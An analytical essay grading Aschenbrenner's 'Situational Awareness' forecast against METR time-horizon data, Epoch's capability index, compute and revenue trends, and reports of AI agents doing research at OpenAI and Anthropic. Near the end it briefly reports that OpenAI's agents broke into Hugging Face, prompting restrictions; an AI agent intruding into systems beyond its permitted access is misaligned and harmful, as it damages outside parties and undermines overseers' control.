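The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

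The curve of success rate against task length is often fairly flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would complete 28 per cent of tasks that take a person 24 hours, yet fail 3 or 4 per cent of one-minute tasks. It would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

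### The two jumps in task length

Thomas Kwa and others at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with data going back to GPT-2. METR (2026) then revised its set of tasks, raising the number from 170 to 228, and re-measured some of the models. It didn't re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because that would have required large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The two-second figure for GPT-2's year comes from a summary of METR's data by Globaia, a group that makes science visualisations.

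| Model | Release | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
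| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | about 16 hours |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about 160x on the original tasks, or about 105x if the revised figure for GPT-4 is more accurate. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew about 200x. On this measure, a second jump at least as large as the first had happened by February 2026, almost two years before Aschenbrenner's deadline. The second jump took 2.9 years, compared with 4.1 for the first. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, raises the growth since GPT-4 to about 270x. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the source for the Mythos figure, repeats METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

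METR corrected a fitting error in March 2026, after publishing most of the revised figures. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives rounded April values of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On these values, growth since GPT-4 was 45x for GPT-5 and 180x for Opus 4.6, so the conclusion doesn't change.

In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), with tasks much longer than any in the old collection. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is almost 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but the comparison is rough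 because the working-week figure is secondhand and METR changed the tasks again.

### Weak points in the comparison

Changing the tasks can greatly change the measured growth in time horizon. On METR's original task collection, the horizon grew 25x from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the revised collection, GPT-4's horizon was 35 per cent shorter and GPT-5's was 55 per cent longer, so the growth became 61x. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in their mix of difficulty, and regards the revised collection as an improvement.

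Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to find an upper limit, and METR's interval for its time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Combining the extreme ends of the intervals for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 gives growth of 46x to about 2,500x. At 46x, the jump from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be clearly smaller than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

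Even so, the noise hasn't consistently made the models look better than they are. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but it concludes that her forecast was much too conservative.

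A more basic problem is that comparing ratios treats a doubling from two seconds to four as equal to a doubling from six hours to twelve. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took models from single quick answers to small pieces of work, and progress since then has taken them from there to projects. Measured in hours, the second jump is more than a hundred times larger. Ratios are a reasonable choice because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but that only makes them convenient to plot and doesn't show that equal ratios represent equal progress.

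METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually check the result. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon is comparable to a freelancer or a new employee rather than someone who knows the project well.

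The November update added tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that progress since GPT-4 has been uneven, but they can't show how it compares with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because nobody gave GPT-2 or the original GPT-4 the same tasks.

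*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay published the same month on Ramez Naam's website, uses OpenAI's data on how its staff work with AI. In that data, the length of real research tasks that models could handle with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict. This is a good reason to doubt that a 200x longer horizon means models can take on 200x longer jobs in an office. But a similar gap weakens the criticism, because OpenAI has no such records for GPT-2, and a measure based on real work might have made the first jump look smaller too.

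### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's overall index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do. It gives each model a single score by linking many benchmarks together. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results allow a comparison of A with C. The method assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

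score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores.

Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, leaving out models with fewer than four results. METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks, so it and the ECI aren't fully independent. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

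GPT-4 scores about 126 (125.8 in one edition, 126.2 in a later one), and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 at its release in September 2026. That 41-point rise over three and a half years is about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The index has no matching figure for the first jump because it excludes models from before 2023, which have too few results on the benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI once extended the scores back to December 2021, warning that they were highly uncertain, but even those scores start almost three years after GPT-2.

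The scores of weaker models from early 2023 give a rough lower bound on the first jump. Meta's LLaMA-7B, with almost five times GPT-2's parameters and far more training text, scores 96. Cerebras-GPT-13B, with nearly nine times GPT-2's parameters, scores 82, with an interval of 68 to 91. If GPT-2 would have scored no higher than either model, the first jump was at least 30 points measured from LLaMA-7B and 44 measured from Cerebras-GPT-13B. The second jump would then be about the same size or somewhat smaller, which is less favourable to Aschenbrenner than METR's result. The bound is loose because scores at the bottom of the scale are so uncertain, and GPT-2 might have scored much lower than these models.

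### A break in the trend

Progress since GPT-4 has been uneven. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning training. Scores also jumped when reasoning models appeared. In mid-September 2024, the line fitted to reasoning models was at about 137 and the line for other models was at about 133, a gap of more than half a year's progress at the slower rate.

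The slower rate depends partly on where the line begins. GPT-4 is the first model in Epoch's fit to the non-reasoning models, and it scored three points above the fitted line, which makes later growth look slower. When Epoch included data from before 2023, it found growth of about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which is still a clear acceleration. The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imperfect, because Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

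Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the break on four measures by fitting different curves to older results and checking how well they predicted newer ones. ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch warns that the three measures showing acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

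High scores also don't guarantee competence in a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### One jump, chosen afterwards

GPT-4 had about five orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, so comparing them measures the gain in ability over that range. The forecast depends on the gain over the next five. The two gains would be equal if ability rose by the same amount with each order of magnitude, but two data points can't show whether it does, even if ability is measured perfectly.

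The gain in ability from each OOM of effective compute changed even within the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump, which Aschenbrenner uses to estimate that gain. The time horizon grew 4.5x from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 36x from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Physical compute rose by 2.2 OOMs in the first step and 1.8 in the second, and adding 0.5 OOM a year for better methods brings the totals to about 2.8 and 3.2. Each OOM of effective compute therefore multiplied the horizon by 1.7 in the first step and by about 3 in the second. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, which probably explains some of the difference.

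He also chose the jump after seeing it. The most striking stretch of a series tends to start unusually low and end unusually high, and the next stretch is usually less extreme. GPT-2 was small for its time, which left room for a quick catch-up that couldn't be repeated. GPT-4 was unusually good for its time. Claude 3 Opus didn't overtake it on the ECI until almost a year later, and then by just 0.3 points, so someone who measured progress over that year alone would have concluded that it had stopped.

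The high finish is a smaller problem than the low start. GPT-4 was about three points above the fitted line, while the first jump was at least 30 points.

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024, so progress since then is a fair test of it. METR introduced its measure of task length nine months later, so he can't have chosen it to suit his argument, although he never named it as the test either. The strong growth in task length is better evidence for rapid progress than the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump was, because he didn't know about that growth when he made the forecast.

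Progress since GPT-4 is weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's explanation. If the best models had stayed on Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, they would have scored about 145 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score is 22 points above that, more than half of the total rise since GPT-4. This estimate is crude, because developers might have pushed non-reasoning models further if they hadn't turned to reasoning. But the largest known training run grew by only 1.4 OOMs in the 2.3 years after GPT-4, compared with 4 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected more unhobbling, so this doesn't contradict his forecast. It means that larger training runs contributed much more to the first jump than to the second, and that a future jump could depend on another new method that nobody can yet put on a trend line.

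## The forecast for 2027 against the record so far

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can grade it yet. But by November 2026, more than three-quarters of the time between GPT-4 and that deadline had passed, enough to fill in most of his tally of gains and assess how close models have come to doing the job he named, AI researcher or engineer.

### The ledger to September 2026

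GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. If effective compute were growing evenly towards his best guess of 5 OOMs, it would have grown about 3.6 OOMs by then.

| Source of growth since GPT-4 | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.4 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.7 OOMs (3x a year) | 2.7 OOMs (6x a year) |
| Effective compute, total | 3.1 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs |
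| Reasoning training | about 1 OOM more | at least partly included above |

The figures for physical compute come from the rough estimate for Astra. One online commentator guesses from Anthropic's total chip supply that Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which would also be 1.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4.

Double counting is most likely in the last row, because the 6x rate already includes some of the gain from reasoning training and the 3x rate doesn't. Three and a half years at 3x, plus the 1 OOM that Ho and Berg estimated for reasoning, comes to 2.7 OOMs, the same as three and a half years at 6x. The two totals may well measure the same progress. Anyone who added the higher estimates and then another OOM for reasoning would get 5.4 OOMs and wrongly conclude that the 100,000-fold rise had arrived more than a year early.

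Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of his totals, so the fairest comparison excludes gains from reasoning and assumes efficiency improves 3x a year. That gives 3.1–3.4 OOMs so far, slightly behind his schedule. At the same pace, the total would reach about 4.2–4.6 OOMs by the end of 2027, within his range of 3–6 but below his best guess. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the total would pass 5 OOMs around the middle of 2027. Whether his forecast is on track therefore depends mostly on the efficiency rate.

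### Capability against inputs

If better methods added 0.43 OOM a year, effective compute rose by about 5.8 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR's time horizon grew about 160x over the same period, or roughly 2.4x per OOM.

The horizon grew about 200x from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute Opus 4.6 took. If it used as much as Grok 4 (1.4 OOMs above GPT-4), and methods improved 3x a year, effective compute had risen by 2.8 OOMs and each OOM multiplied the horizon by about 6.6. Counting another OOM for reasoning lowers that multiplier to 4, still well above the earlier rate.

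Measured by task length, capability has grown faster than the inputs. Aschenbrenner would presumably attribute this to unhobbling. But METR's time horizon may exaggerate the gain in general ability, because most of its tasks are the kind on which reinforcement learning helps most. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't go back far enough to show whether it does, though the index shows no recent slowdown. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

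### The June 2025 audit

A year after the essay, Nathan Delisle checked its numbers in an audit on LessWrong. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls the audit one of two excellent evaluations of the forecast. Delisle drew each of Aschenbrenner's growth rates as a line and measured how far public figures were from it in mid-2025. He separated the "drivers" of progress (the first three rows below) from "indicators" such as spending and electricity.

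| Item | Forecast for mid-2025 | What Delisle found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.5 OOM a year | Grok 3 about 0.4 OOM above the line, most rivals below it | Plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.4–0.8 OOM a year | On track |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.2–0.9 OOM a year | Reasonable, very noisy |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100s or equivalent | 100,000–150,000 | Behind |
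| Investment | $300 billion a year | about $320 billion at four companies | On track |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15–20 million | 12–16 million | On track |
| AI's share of TSMC's advanced output | around 15 per cent | 6–7 per cent | On track |
| Best annual revenue rate | $10 billion by early 2025 | $13 billion at Microsoft | Met, but growth too slow |
| Power for the largest run | 0.3 GW | about 0.15 GW | Behind |
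| AI's share of US electricity | 3 per cent | 2.3–2.9 per cent | On track |

Delisle concluded that the public evidence roughly supported the forecast, but several of his verdicts are more favorable than his figures justify. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was devoting less than half the predicted share of its output to AI, yet he counted that checkpoint as met. His electricity figure includes power that companies had contracted for but weren't yet receiving, so it can't confirm a forecast about consumption in 2025. The $320 billion covers everything the four companies planned to build, including things unrelated to AI, though he reasoned that spending by other firms would make up the difference.

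The efficiency estimate has a more serious problem. Delisle multiplied gains from better optimisers, mixture of experts and better data to get 3.5x on cautious assumptions and 10x on generous ones. He then spread them over "the 15 months since GPT-4", although 27 months had passed by the time of the audit. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24–0.44 OOM a year, and even the higher figure is below Aschenbrenner's rate. Some of the evidence also predates GPT-4, including a 2021 paper on mixture of experts. One commenter thought readers should assume that claims of large savings from new optimisers are wrong until somebody uses the optimiser in a big training run. Multiplying the gains also assumes that they don't overlap, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often do.

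Delisle relied on jumps in test scores to assess unhobbling. Reinforcement learning raised one DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent, which he describes as a 4.5x jump. A score 4.5 times as high doesn't mean the training was worth 4.5 times the compute, and he admits that the conversion isn't rigorous. Aschenbrenner's chapter on the OOMs gives no yearly rate for unhobbling, so there was little to test.

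The compute estimates were the most solid part of the audit, and later figures support Aschenbrenner slightly more. Delisle placed GPT-4.5 0.2–0.5 OOM below the line, but Epoch AI's later estimate puts it almost exactly on the line. Grok 3 moves from 0.4 OOM above the line to about 0.3 above. Delisle's argument about Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth is less convincing. Epoch's figure put the model 0.76 OOM below the line, and Delisle suggested that counting overheads such as communication between chips might close most of the gap. But communication slows chips down while adding almost nothing to the number of operations, and he made no similar adjustment for GPT-4.

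### The same lines in 2026

The cluster forecast has slipped further. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents. GPT-6 Astra trained on just over 100,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.6 OOM short of the forecast. Physical compute has stayed closer to its trend line than this suggests, because a smaller cluster can perform as many operations as a larger one if it runs for longer.

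Aschenbrenner also forecast that the best annual rate of AI revenue would reach $20–40 billion by the end of 2025 and $100 billion by the middle of 2026. In *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March 2026, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. Revenue came out as the clearest miss, at $60 billion against the forecast $100 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, with the deadline still months away. If revenue doubled every six months, as the forecast assumed, it would grow from $60 billion in March to about $85 billion by the end of June. It would then reach $100 billion a month or two late, which hardly matters to the argument about capability.

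*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, names a different prediction as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind as the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods, but they haven't fallen behind as he predicted. The scorecard grades three major predictions as on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each grade, which makes it more useful than most commentary on the essay.

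### The work of an AI researcher

Aschenbrenner sets more than one standard in Situational Awareness. At first models only have to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but by the end they must automate nearly all work that people could do remotely. A model could do most research engineering and still fall far short of that last standard.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. Fewer of them needed technical help from colleagues, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for lack of demand. But people had intervened at least once in more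 than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

OpenAI, the company best placed to make Aschenbrenner's forecast come true, aims to build a full "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, three months after his deadline. That system is still meant to work under human supervision, so the plan comes close to the forecast but falls short on timing and autonomy.

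A second report, from November, offers figures that can be checked against the deadline. OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* report (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula for time horizons, fitted to these numbers with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would reach about 15 hours, or two working days, by the end of 2027. That is shorter than the weeks-long projects Aschenbrenner expects agents to complete on their own.

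The calculation is crude because it fits a curve to two points and extends it 14 months. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Such changes could also hide some of the improvement, if researchers gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them. Still, 2.2 hours is much shorter than the 12 hours or more that METR measured for the best models on self-contained tasks.

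Success also varied widely with the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT reports 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building the environments in which models train. An engineer who could do only the easier tasks wouldn't keep the job, but might still be useful to colleagues. In an OpenAI poll cited by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

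The ideas still come mainly from people. The researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

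Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development in which Claude takes the lead. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The measure is based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude counts as leading at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large pieces under close direction, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes AL5 as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and building, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement. That is close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research at AL4 and still not meet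 that definition.

Both companies are evaluating their own products. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't inspect. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

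Independent tests are few, and their results are less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, but they fit the pattern inside OpenAI, where agents can carry out much of the work and people still judge what is worth doing. The amount of work agents do well has grown quickly. In the CORE-Bench test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

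### How much faster research goes

If models were taking over research, progress should speed up. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff, training information and results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In September, Anthropic itself had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are compatible, since METR's range includes speeds well below double.

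METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist people. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

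A doubling is far less than some employees feel they are getting. In informal polls on Slack, a few put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. The gap is what Amdahl's law would predict. The law describes how the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share f of the work takes no time at all and everything else goes at its old pace, the whole process speeds up by

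1 / (1 − f)

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads became instantaneous, the overall speedup would be only 1.35x. Reaching 2x would require half the work to become instantaneous, or a larger share to speed up by less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which limits the gain from writing code faster.

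### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner also forecast a "drop-in remote worker" for 2027. It would join a company like a new employee, read the documents, send messages on Slack, use ordinary software and complete projects on its own. He wrote that models needed enough background on the company, the ability to work for a long time without losing track of the task, and the ability to use a computer.

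Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, describes employees who use agents heavily but still have to manage them. By August, the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that these hours measure computing and tool use, not how much of the output was useful. In some teams, reading everything the interactive sessions produced would take more than half the working week.

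Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* adds that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that works in minutes and waits for a busy person will be idle most of the time even if it asks few questions, so this figure makes agents seem more dependent on people than they are. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, which is a better sign of how much human effort agents need. A drop-in AI worker should need less of this as it improves.

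Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上* reports that employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of them. Because of AI, about two-thirds had cut hiring, while ten had hired more people. Nine had reduced outsourcing, which may be the closest equivalent to replacing remote workers. These companies were already paying for Claude and Anthropic chose whom to interview, so a typical firm has probably changed less.

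This counts only a little against Aschenbrenner, because he predicted slow adoption at this stage. He thought models short of a drop-in worker would take so much tedious integration that many firms would still be working on it when drop-in workers arrived, and that firms could adopt those almost at once. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect. It is plausible, but it means that weak adoption before the deadline can't count as evidence that the forecast is failing. A better test is whether models still need supervision, and so far they do.

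### Whether the reasons hold

The broad direction of the forecast has held up well. Models have moved from answering questions to carrying out research engineering, as Aschenbrenner predicted. By the end of 2027, an agent seems likely to handle most of an AI engineer's routine work. A system that fully replaces the researcher by then seems less likely, judging by OpenAI's target and its success rates.

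Developers might also choose to slow down, which would threaten the timetable but isn't among the mainly technical risks he lists. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra that summer after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the week after new security rules on 7 August, the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but computing reassigned to other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. A pause of this kind delays one model but does little to reduce the company's total research.

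Aschenbrenner's explanation has held up less well than his forecast. The largest training runs didn't start growing again until five months after the first reasoning models appeared. Capability was already rising faster by then, so more physical compute can't have started the acceleration.

The case for scale is stronger for some later models. The commentator who guessed at Claude Mythos's compute suspects that larger or better pre-training explains much of its lead, and cites leaked information that it belongs to a new class of Anthropic models bigger than Opus. If so, Mythos supports Aschenbrenner's account, but progress might slow again after this one-time increase in size. METR's study, however, found that growth in compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration and that AI assistance explained most of it.

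Aschenbrenner also expected AI to speed up AI research, but only after models could do a researcher's job, and his straight-line extrapolations to 2027 leave out this speedup. If METR is right, the speedup began while people were still doing much of that job. Progress could then exceed his trend lines even if hardware and human-led research fall short of them. His forecast could therefore come true by 2027 without showing that 5 OOMs of effective compute produce the capability gain he expected.

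## How long the inputs can keep growing

In an addendum to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that effective compute will grow by more than 10 OOMs over the 2020s, followed by "a slow slog" after the early 2030s. By comparison, Moore's law, the historical trend towards cheaper and faster chips, brought only 1–1.5 OOMs a decade at its best. His 2027 deadline falls before the slowdown, but the slowdown matters a great deal if 5 OOMs on top of GPT-4 aren't enough.

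### Why he counts OOMs instead of years

Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI would arrive soon because he saw no reason to think this decade was special. Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive might spread the probability evenly over many decades, which leaves little for the 2020s. He now thinks people should spread it over orders of magnitude of effective compute, so that the years when effective compute grows fastest get the most probability.

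Suppose AGI needs up to 15 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, and each OOM is equally likely to be the last one needed. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from 2023 to 2031 and by a quarter of an OOM a year after that. The chance that AGI arrives is then 6.7 per cent in each year up to 2031, or 53 per cent in total, and 1.7 per cent in each later year. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the remaining 7 OOMs take another 28 years.

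The 15-OOM range is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With a range of 30 OOMs, the chance of AGI by 2031 falls to 27 per cent, and the rest of the range takes 88 years to cover. So the argument implies that AGI is more likely to arrive this decade than in any other, but it can't show that AGI probably will. Aschenbrenner accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how many OOMs AGI needs.

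Aschenbrenner also assumes that progress depends on orders of magnitude of effective compute and hardly at all on time. Reasoning training fits this assumption poorly, because it sharply raised ability with little extra training compute. If finding such ideas mainly takes years of research, slower growth in compute would delay AGI less than he suggests.

### Money

Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow because companies can't keep multiplying their budgets, designers can specialise chips for AI only once, and most of the best technical people will already be working on AI. Spending is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x.

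Five more years of fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic to about $41 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the world's workers together earn about $60 trillion a year. Growth therefore has to slow within a few years, even if investors remain enthusiastic. Aschenbrenner puts the practical limit at a cluster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Beyond that, he thinks budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2 per cent a year.

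Chips would still improve. Epoch estimated in a 2024 study that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, which is 0.15 OOM a year. If budgets also grew by 2 per cent a year, physical compute would grow by about 0.16 OOM a year, a third of Aschenbrenner's trend. Three OOMs would then take almost 19 years instead of 6. Even that rate may be optimistic, because some past gains came from steps that designers can't repeat many times. For example, they moved from 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which leaves few bits to remove. Nvidia's H100 chip does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

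Budgets could also stop growing much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue. Their budgets therefore depend on what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can change quickly.

### Chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 4 OOMs above GPT-4, about as far as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. These OOMs count only physical compute, and Aschenbrenner expects only 2–3 of them by the end of 2027.

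| Constraint | Supply Epoch thought possible by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.7–4.2 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 3.0–5.0 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.7–5.4 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5–7.0 |
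| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 5.2–6.7 |

Latency is the most distant limit. Training adjusts the model after each batch of text, so the batches have to run one after another. Extra chips can't make a training run shorter than the number of batches multiplied by the minimum time for each.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, or 27 megawatts (MW) in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed, and training to last 3 times as long. The run would then need

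27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

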